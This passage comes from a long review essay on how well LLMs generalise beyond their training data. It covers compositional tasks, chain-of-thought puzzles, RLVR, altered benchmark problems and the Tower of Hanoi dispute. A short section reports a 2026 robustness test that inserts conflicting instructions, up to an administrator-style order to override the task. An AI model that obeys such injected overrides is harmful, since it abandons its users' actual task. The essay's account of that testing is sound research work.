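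Other researchers soon got better results with different networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks with attention generalised on SCAN to some degree. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, a design borrowed from image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. But their errors followed no pattern, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

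Lake and Baroni suspected that this weakness was partly why networks needed so much training data. Unlike the networks, a person who learns the invented adjective "daxy" can use it at once in any number of sentences.

Six years later, the same two researchers largely fixed the failure on new combinations by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small tasks, each with its own miniature grammar. An invented word could mean different things in different tasks, so memorising meanings didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples in each task and then combine them. It learned to do this well, and Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the systematic ability to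 combine known parts. The network still failed when SCAN required longer outputs than it had practised.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect. After training on a whole distribution of tasks, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from the examples it had to learn from.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review, raises the objection that these networks may not have gone beyond their training, because the test tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. This is partly fair, since Lake and Baroni's network had practised learning new grammars and was tested on learning another one. But adults have also had years of practice at learning new words, and people still count it as generalisation when they use "daxy" correctly. The result shows that a network can treat a new combination as routine if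 its training rewards learning how to combine things. It does not show whether a network can handle a task whose whole form is unfamiliar.

### Functions outside the practised families

Lake and Baroni's network learned each new grammar from examples in its input, without further changes to its weights. LLMs do something similar when a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni tested the limits of this ability in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained transformers on pairs of numbers instead of text. Each pair consisted of an input to a function and the function's output. The functions came from a few families, such as linear functions and sine waves.

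A model trained on certain families of functions could use a few input-output pairs from a new function in one of those families to identify the family and predict further values almost as well as possible. It did badly on functions outside those families, including blends of functions from two families it handled well. Yadlowsky and his colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on a fundamental ability to generalise.

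The experiment shows that training a model to learn in context does not necessarily make it a general-purpose learner, since these models learned to recognise and fit the kinds of function they were trained on. Some commentators took the result as proof that LLMs cannot generalise. That conclusion is too strong, because the models had never seen text and nothing in their training suggested that functions from two families could be added together.

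### Letter puzzles with written-out reasoning

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether writing out reasoning steps, often called a chain of thought, helps a model with unfamiliar problems. They used strings of letters and two main operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Given APPL and the instruction to apply F1 and then F2, a model should write NCCY as its working and CCYN as its answer.

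The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch, then changed one feature of the problems at a time. The table shows how often the models got both the working and the answer right.

| What changed | Training problems | Test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| Combination | F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 0.01% |
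| One operation | F1–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% |
| Both operations | F1–F1 | F2–F2 | 0% |
| Length of string | four letters | three or five letters | 0% |

The zero scores on new operations are not evidence against neural networks, because a person or a symbolic program would also fail. "F2" is an arbitrary label, and a model that was never trained on it cannot infer that it moves a letter to the end.

The new combination is a fairer test because each operation had appeared in both positions during training. The models always wrote the intermediate string correctly, then nearly always gave the wrong answer. In training, problems that began with F2 had always continued with F1, and Zhao and colleagues think the models copied the most similar pair they had seen. Even a rare correct answer could be a coincidence. Both operations turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one to that string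 still gets the right answer.

Models trained only on F1–F2 and tested on F2–F1 did the opposite. They got the working wrong every time but still got every answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. The researchers then paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, where the order does matter. When they swapped that pair's order, the models got both the working and the answer wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the steps it wrote down.

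The failures on length are harder to excuse, since most people who can shift four letters can shift five. When a string was longer or shorter than four letters, the models removed or added letters to make it four. They did this less when the researchers grouped the training text and cut it into pieces of varying length, but not when they padded every example to one fixed length.

To vary the format, the researchers replaced or deleted parts of the problem, or inserted a meaningless extra token. Accuracy fell steadily as they made more of these changes, and insertions did the most damage. The extra token had never appeared in training, so a model trained from scratch had no chance to learn to ignore it.

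Small additions to the training data repaired some failures quickly. After further training on 0.015% of the unseen combinations, the models could handle them. For the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 0.015% would be about 70 examples. The models had evidently learned most of what they needed and lacked only a few examples of how to combine it. People need fewer than 70 examples, but learning the task again from the beginning would take far more.

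Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove an upper limit on error, but it adds little to their case. If errors run from 0 to 1, the average error in use is at most the error in training, plus twice the distance between the distributions in training and in use, plus a term that shrinks with more data. When the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least 2, so any average error from 0 to 1 is consistent with the theorem.

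To see whether the findings carried over to real LLMs, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same puzzles. Both scored 100% on the familiar problems, but on new combinations LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, both failed almost completely on problems with one or three. This check is useful but limited, because the notation was unfamiliar to the models, which had answered at random before fine-tuning, and they had to learn it from the same handful of combinations. The experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning produces a narrow skill, even in a model trained on a great deal of text. It doesn't show how either model would have done with an explanation of the two operations in English.

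### What more variety changes

Two operations make only four ordered pairs. A network can memorise three pairs about as easily as it can learn both operations and a rule for chaining them, so the training data did little to favour learning the rule. That would also explain why Zhao and colleagues' larger models failed in the same way as their small ones.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, gave networks many more combinations. In their main experiment, each task was a mathematical function built by adding together up to three of 16 modules, each at one of several strengths. There are 696 ways to choose the modules, not counting the different strengths. They trained plain feedforward networks, which are simpler than transformers, on some of the tasks and tested them on the others. On combinations they had never seen, the networks had an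 R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. For large enough networks, it made little difference whether the researchers described each task in words, in scrambled numbers or through a few examples.

Making the networks bigger helped, even though a bigger network also has more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that memorising becomes harder than learning the general solution as the number of combinations grows. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task, and a network that stored every task separately would have to grow at the same rate. They proved that a network can approximate the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They did not prove that gradient descent will find that solution,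 but in their experiments it usually did.

The model generalized to new combinations of modules only when the training tasks covered the modules well. It performed worse if a module never appeared, if some modules appeared only with each other, or if a few modules were rare. Having a few very common modules did not hurt performance. The paper's first title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, overstated this result.

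*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and the diversity of training data for image models separately, and found that performance on new combinations depended on diversity rather than amount. An older language study, *-CFQ* (2020), found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, although more data continued to help.

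These results narrow Marcus's first premise, about cases far from the training examples. A new combination can be easy for a network if its training covered the parts and many other ways of combining them. If a part is missing, more data about the other parts will not teach it to the network.

Applying this to an LLM is difficult because nobody has a list of the modules that make up written language, or knows which of them are rare. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the process that generates real-world data is mostly unknown, which leaves open what sort of training set would be enough. They did find one measurement that can be applied to other models. When their networks succeeded on new combinations, a simple linear formula could identify the modules in a task from the network's internal activity. In four image generators, the same kind of measurement was higher for the types of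 scene that the generators composed successfully. This result is a correlation, and it comes from image generators rather than LLMs.

### Reinforcement learning and the return to guessing

The networks in the experiments above learned by imitating correct outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead rewards any method that reaches a right answer, so it might produce skills that generalize further beyond the training data. Pang and Wang tested this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026). They note several encouraging results from other groups, including a study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which RLVR extended a model's ability to combine string functions.

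Pang and Wang give the model a short program that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and ask it to find several different inputs that would produce that output. In one example, the program adds the first and last digits of the input, takes the remainder after division by 5 and makes that the new first digit. It then replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by 5, and drops the last digit. The model has to find inputs that give 424331344.

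Working backwards makes this easy. The middle eight digits can be 24331344, and the first and last digits must add up to 4, or to 4 more than a multiple of 5. For example, 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442 all work. Guessing whole strings is impractical, since a random ten-digit string has about a one in two million chance of being right.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 18 functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two inputs. The model then scored just over 90% on six functions it had not trained on, so it hadn't merely memorised the 18. However, Pang and Wang had deliberately built those six from similar components.

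They then made the problems harder in several ways. When they asked for three to six inputs, accuracy stayed above 80%. When they used new functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, as in the example above, accuracy fell to 6%. The model derived the digits from the program in 85% of its attempts on familiar problems, but in less than half on the three hardest sets, where it otherwise guessed complete strings and checked them. In most failures, the model was still guessing when it ran out of space.

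The model had learned a method that applied to the new problems and could carry it out, yet it often didn't use it, so a failure on outliers may not mean that a model is unable to solve them. Pang and Wang also found that they could predict from the model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would derive or guess. These predictions were far from perfect, but they were more accurate than predictions based only on the function and the set of problems. The model seems to have partly chosen its method before analysing the problem.

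To remedy this, they added an equal number of problems with exactly one correct input. The test asks for several, but guessing almost never succeeds on the added problems, so nearly all the reward goes to attempts that derive the input by working backwards. On the functions that change the length, the share of such attempts rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy rose from 6% to 25%. Over three runs with different random seeds, average accuracy was 5.3% without the added problems and 21.7% with them.

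That is a fourfold improvement, but the score is still only about a quarter of the maximum. Choosing the right method was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers used three single-answer problems for every ordinary one, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate than with the equal mix. It made more arithmetic errors and sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem asked for. Adding more functions of the original type did not help either, so variety in the training data isn't enough if all of it reinforces the same bad habit.

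The remedy may also have improved performance on ordinary mathematics problems. Across six sets of these problems, average accuracy was 35.1% for the original model, 35.9% after the first kind of training and 39.8% with the remedy. However, some of the sets are very small. On the 30 problems of a 2025 competition, the number of correct answers rose from one with the original model to three with the remedy.

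The choice of model limits the result more. Pang and Wang rejected Llama-3.1-8B as too weak because it reached only 27% on familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B as too strong because it reached 98% after 20 steps of training, which left nothing to study. The collapse into guessing is therefore a finding about a model at the edge of its ability. It remains to be tested whether a much stronger model would do the same on problems that are hard for it.

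### Learning to run any program

The most complete success in this line of work is *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (April 2026). Xu, Yang and colleagues created MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights, tiny by current standards, to execute MicroPy programs one step at a time. Each step either looks something up, such as a variable's value, or replaces an expression with a simpler one.

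The training programs were random and did nothing useful, and none took more than 128 steps. People wrote the 252 test programs to copy, add and multiply binary numbers and to solve small logic problems. The model got every token right on all of them, including the longest, which took 7,552 steps.

Accuracy slightly below that would have been of little use. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 7,552-step program correctly only 47% of the time.

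Two features of the design explain why training on short programs was enough for long ones. The software around the model deletes each finished piece of work and keeps only the result, so the model never has to read more than 4,096 tokens, however long the program runs. The random programs also covered every type of step in the language, so each step of a new test program resembles steps from training. SCAN's networks had to produce a long output with no such help. The result is partly evidence against Marcus's argument, because a network learned a general procedure from examples, but it also partly supports his argument, because the network needed a symbolic scaffold to apply that procedure to long programs.

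Xu and colleagues also report two failures in models trained on data with gaps. One model had to copy a list of 52 entries in a single step, longer than anything it had written in training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, named the wrong object in the next position, and copied the rest correctly. Another model had almost never seen a function that takes no inputs. On a program containing one, it made seven errors in 3,544 lines, which spoiled the whole run. In both cases, the model trained on data that included the missing pattern handled it correctly. The researchers had suspected both gaps beforehand and present them as illustrations, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

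Wider sampling works well when somebody knows what to sample. The designers of MicroPy could list every type of step in their language, but nobody can do that for medicine or everyday conversation. Automatic methods can do part of the search for what to sample. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, connected RLVR to programs that generate puzzles with adjustable settings. Their method looks for settings at which the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, because the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. It then makes small changes to those settings to find new ones.

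On one puzzle, this method scored 71.8, against 33.3 for a baseline, and kept improving after the baselines had levelled off. The model had not practised on the settings used in the test, so the gains weren't confined to the exact problems it had seen. But the method is limited to the range its generator covers, and somebody still has to write the generator and a program to check the answers.

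## Familiar problems with the details changed

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial LLM was trained on, but some problems are so common online that its training data must include them many times. Researchers can change a detail in one of these problems and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. Some changes should make no difference to anyone who understands the problem. Others reverse the answer, so a model that repeats the familiar solution gets it wrong.

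In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to show a goat. The player should now switch to the last door, because the first pick is right only one time in three, and the rest of the time the car is behind the last door. Replacing the goats with cabbages doesn't change the answer, but using only two doors does. When the host opens the door the player did not pick and shows a goat, the car must be behind the player's door, so the player should stay. A model that recommends switching because it doubles the chance of winning has matched the story to the familiar problem without working through the changed version.

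One such mistake is weak evidence that a model relies on the original problem. A drop in accuracy across hundreds of pairs is better evidence, but the altered versions may simply be harder, or the model may have misread the changes or taken them for typing errors.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out misreading in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven tasks, each in its usual form and under changed rules. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers. Base 9 has no digit 9, so addition carries at nine instead of ten, and 27 + 62 equals 100. Anyone who understands carrying in base 10 can work this out, perhaps slowly.

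The researchers also asked each model to name the number after a given one, to check that it had understood the instruction. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent. For the additions, they prompted it to think step by step.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Adding, with no worked examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
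| Adding, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most base-9 additions wrong. A base's familiarity seems to matter more than its closeness to 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

Sixteen worked examples closed most of the gap, raising GPT-4's score from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the rest, because the gains were levelling off. Still, the improvement came without any change to the weights, which suggests that GPT-4 already had most of the skill but often failed to apply it. Similarly, Pang and Wang's small model could work backwards from a program but often guessed instead.

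The drop in accuracy varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a Python program would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8% in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell only from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

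On most tasks the models still beat chance under the changed rules, and those that did better on the usual version tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They hypothesized that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were short of time, but would manage given long enough. How to interpret the models' drop in performance depends a good deal on whether they are right about people.

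### The pull of likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures of this sort from the way LLMs learn. They reasoned that a system trained on autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it, should do better at common tasks than at rare ones. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where the likelihood of the text is irrelevant.

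"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect if the model could not reliably decode the letters and produced plausible words instead. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

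The same thing happened with arithmetic. GPT-4 gave the right answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

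McCoy and colleagues picked tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to struggle, so their figures don't show how often it failed in ordinary use. They do show that its accuracy fell as the text became less likely. The decline was gradual, with no obvious cutoff, whereas Marcus describes networks that cope inside the training distribution and break down outside it.

Their analysis covered only next-word prediction, not the later stages of training. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), looked at OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. On many of the tests, o1 did substantially better than earlier LLMs, but it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text. At least in o1, training for reasoning had weakened this bias but not removed it.

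### School problems with an extra clause

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that developers long used to test their models' math skills. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that some of the test questions were in the training data. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting problems. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

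The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

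Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the best models' scores. Several smaller models lost between four and eight points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these drops are not significant under a statistical test that other researchers consider more suitable.

The smaller models do much worse with the extra conditions, but these also make the problems harder for anyone. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version adds a rate of 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so an hour costs $18. A pupil could get the first version right and the second wrong without having memorised anything.

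Adding an irrelevant clause is the most telling change, because the problem takes no more steps to solve. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 15. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause.

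Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. The errors seem to fit that explanation, because nearly every number matters in school problems, and a model that learned from them would tend to use every number in a question. For example, o1-preview calculated a shopping bill at last year's prices because the question mentioned inflation, although the question gave today's prices and was about what the shopper should pay now.

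Some of the added clauses are less clear-cut. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The intended reading is better, but a reader could understandably assume that the questioner mentioned the donation for a reason. The drop in the last column therefore includes some answers that are more defensible than subtracting small kiwis.

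### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known paper in this dispute, and it came from a team at Apple that included several of the same researchers. They kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles bigger. This changes a puzzle's length more than its details, but the comparison works the same way.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

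Solutions to the other puzzles grow more slowly. Checker Jumping asks the player to swap two rows of n checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that don't reason at length. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of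 Hanoi with five disks and almost never with eight.

Two other findings attracted as much attention as the collapse. Near the point where they began to fail, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

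#### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The reply's several objections varied widely in quality.

One objection was that the answers were too long. A move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 needs 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this objection and dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but argued that the models were cutting their answers short. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shortened answers can't be the main explanation, because the models also made illegal moves. With eight disks, they typically made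 their first mistake around move 40 of 255.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) later removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They started to struggle with only four disks, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules or making progress.

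Lawsen also pointed out that even tiny error rates add up over thousands of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed even when they switched off the randomness in its choice of tokens. This doesn't really answer the objection, since a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

Their other figures are better evidence against it. If the models made about one mistake in every 40 moves at every puzzle size, they would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude was nearly perfect at that size, so mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same four puzzles and does base its explanation on compounding errors, but along with the length of the solution it considers the number of moves available and what it calls transition locality.

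The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of the Apple paper counted models as failing when they didn't solve those cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway, though three pairs take only 11 moves to solve.

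Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, but it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. The 100-pair version is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without any actor leaving their agent. Still, the model could keep up a simple routine for nearly 200 crossings, so a long answer is not enough on its own to cause a collapse.

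Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, which fits Marcus's argument fairly well. They also say that nobody can tell which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing what it trained on.

#### Writing a program instead

In the last experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, far too many for the models to write out. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows nothing about reasoning.

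It may indeed be recall, but the result still narrows down what went wrong. The models could state the method but could not reliably carry it out by hand, which would also explain why putting the method in the prompt did not help. For most practical purposes, the failure then matters much less, because a model that can run its own program doesn't need to write out the moves.

A neural network can execute a long procedure exactly, as Xu and colleagues showed with a small transformer that had some help from the software around it.

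#### Marcus's reading

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said the Apple paper confirmed what he had argued since 1998. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-year students do it routinely. If a billion-dollar system couldn't solve it, he wrote, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

Marcus also acknowledged the weakness in the argument, which he had found in an anonymous post on X. Many people get the Tower of Hanoi wrong with eight disks too. He replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, not copy human failings. He added that limited memory can excuse people for losing track, but not LLMs, which have gigabytes of it.

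That is a reasonable thing to want from AGI. But if generally intelligent people can fail at eight disks, the same failure shows that a system is unreliable at long mechanical tasks, not that it lacks general intelligence. Developers can address that unreliability by letting the system run code. Marcus grants that LLMs can sometimes make up for their weaknesses this way, though he adds that they don't write code reliably either.

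Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead researchers, gave Marcus a better argument. Mirzadeh said the models failed even when they were given the method, so they could not have been following a logical process. The team was not claiming that people have no limits. But a person who knows the method and loses their place at move 40 would fail too, and telling these two explanations apart would take a closer look at the mistakes. In the most suspicious case in the paper, Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the method is identical.

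### The same school problems in 2026

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) reuses the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. An LLM rewrote them in thousands of ways. Automatic checks removed about a fifth of the results because the change had not worked as intended, for instance by altering the answer, which left 4,473 variants of seven kinds.

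Six kinds of change keep the right answer the same. They reword the problem, add spelling mistakes, change the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, add unnecessary detail, or add instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh kind makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out what is wrong.

Golsefid summarises each kind with a stability score, which gives more weight to variants that changed more of the text. The score is the sum of c × m divided by the sum of m, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the share of the text that changed. If a model correctly answers a variant with 40% of its text changed but incorrectly answers one with 10% changed, it scores 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, though its plain accuracy is 0.5.

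Surface changes barely affected the two stronger models in the study, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They got 98% and 94% of the original problems right, and their stability scores with irrelevant sentences inserted were 0.97 and 0.95. The irrelevant sentences affected GPT-4o-mini much more. It got 89% of the originals right, but its stability score was 0.68.

Reasoning models may have overcome the problem since the 2024 results, in which one irrelevant clause lowered o1-mini's score from 94.5% to 66%. But the newer test may well be easier, because Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their clauses to look relevant, whereas Golsefid's checks allowed only sentences that an LLM judged irrelevant.

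Conflicting instructions come in five levels of severity, and each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems on at least one level. At the mildest level, the added text only suggests something else, with words like "perhaps". At the strongest, it is written as an administrator's order to override the task. The best of the four models, o4-mini, had a stability score of 0.87, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.74. This weakness matters to anyone using these models, but it's doubtful evidence about reasoning, because developers train models to obey instructions, and a model that follows the wrong one may still be able to do the arithmetic.

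The models did worst on unanswerable problems with an impossible premise. The three models from OpenAI and Google objected to only 7–8% of these and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Oddly, Phi4-mini, the smallest and weakest of the four models, did best, objecting to 47%. When a problem instead left out essential information, the models correctly objected 92–95% of the time.

The prompt may be partly to blame, because it required every model to finish with a number in a fixed format. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave only their final answers, which left little room to object. But the same prompt didn't stop them from objecting when information was missing, so they seem to have noticed gaps in a problem far more easily than absurdities.

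The four models, two of them small, date from 2024 or 2025 and were not the strongest of their time. The study is good evidence that these weaknesses persisted in the first generations of reasoning models, but weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Surveys also lag behind the newest models. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 300 papers and still lists poor out-of-distribution generalisation among the recurring failures, but the papers it charts go up only to 2025.

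### Fixed examples or a fixed weakness

Benjamin Todd complained in February 2025 that this had happened before. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called its failures a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could do most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and a year after that GPT-4 could do most of those.

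Todd says Marcus's next set of failures came from the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, not a reasoning model. For example, it had left several states out of a table of US states. Todd put the questions to o1, which listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. This was an informal check, and Todd changed at least one question, counting vowels in the names of US states instead of Canadian provinces. Still, over five years, most of Marcus's examples did not prove to be lasting limits.

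Marcus replies that fixing examples does not fix the class of errors behind them. This is hard to settle from anecdotes, as the comments under his essay on the Apple paper show. One reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Another had seen a correct solution for nine and wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted the model to get it right.

Both sides would expect a new model to do well on the old examples, so a fair test would need fresh ones. Before the next model came out, critics would choose several kinds of alteration and write a template for each. They would draw problems from the templates at random, keep them private, and give old and new models the same prompts and tools. The test would also include the original problems and some altered ones already public.

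Newer models are better at nearly everything, so the result to compare is the gap between their scores on original and altered problems. Suppose an old model gets 90% of the originals and 60% of the private altered problems right, and a new one gets 98% and 68%. The new model is better, but changing the details still lowers its score by 30 points. If it had closed the gap only on the published altered problems, Marcus would be right about patching. If it got 98% of the originals and 95% of the private altered problems right, Todd would have the better case.

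At least one kind of alteration should also be secret, because a developer can easily generate a million school problems with irrelevant clauses and train a model to ignore them. Such training would fix a whole class of errors, which is more than Marcus gives developers credit for, but it wouldn't be the general solution to outliers that he says is missing.

Golsefid's study meets some of these conditions. The models came out well before the study, so their training data almost certainly didn't include its variants, and the best two still performed well when irrelevant sentences were added. That counts against the idea that developers had fixed only particular published examples. But researchers had been reporting since 2023 that irrelevant sentences cause LLMs to make mistakes, so developers had two years to train against that kind of change before releasing o4-mini.

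## How accuracy depends on how often something appears in the data

Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant clauses, but they can't address the millions of rare facts and situations in the long tail one at a time. People who expect scaling to solve the outlier problem think developers won't need to, because a bigger model trained on more data will already cover more of them. They are right that scaling helps, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how quickly.

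### The arithmetic of the tail

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed one of the simplest possible learners, which memorises the label of every item it sees and fails on any item it has not seen. Its error rate is therefore the chance that the next item is new.

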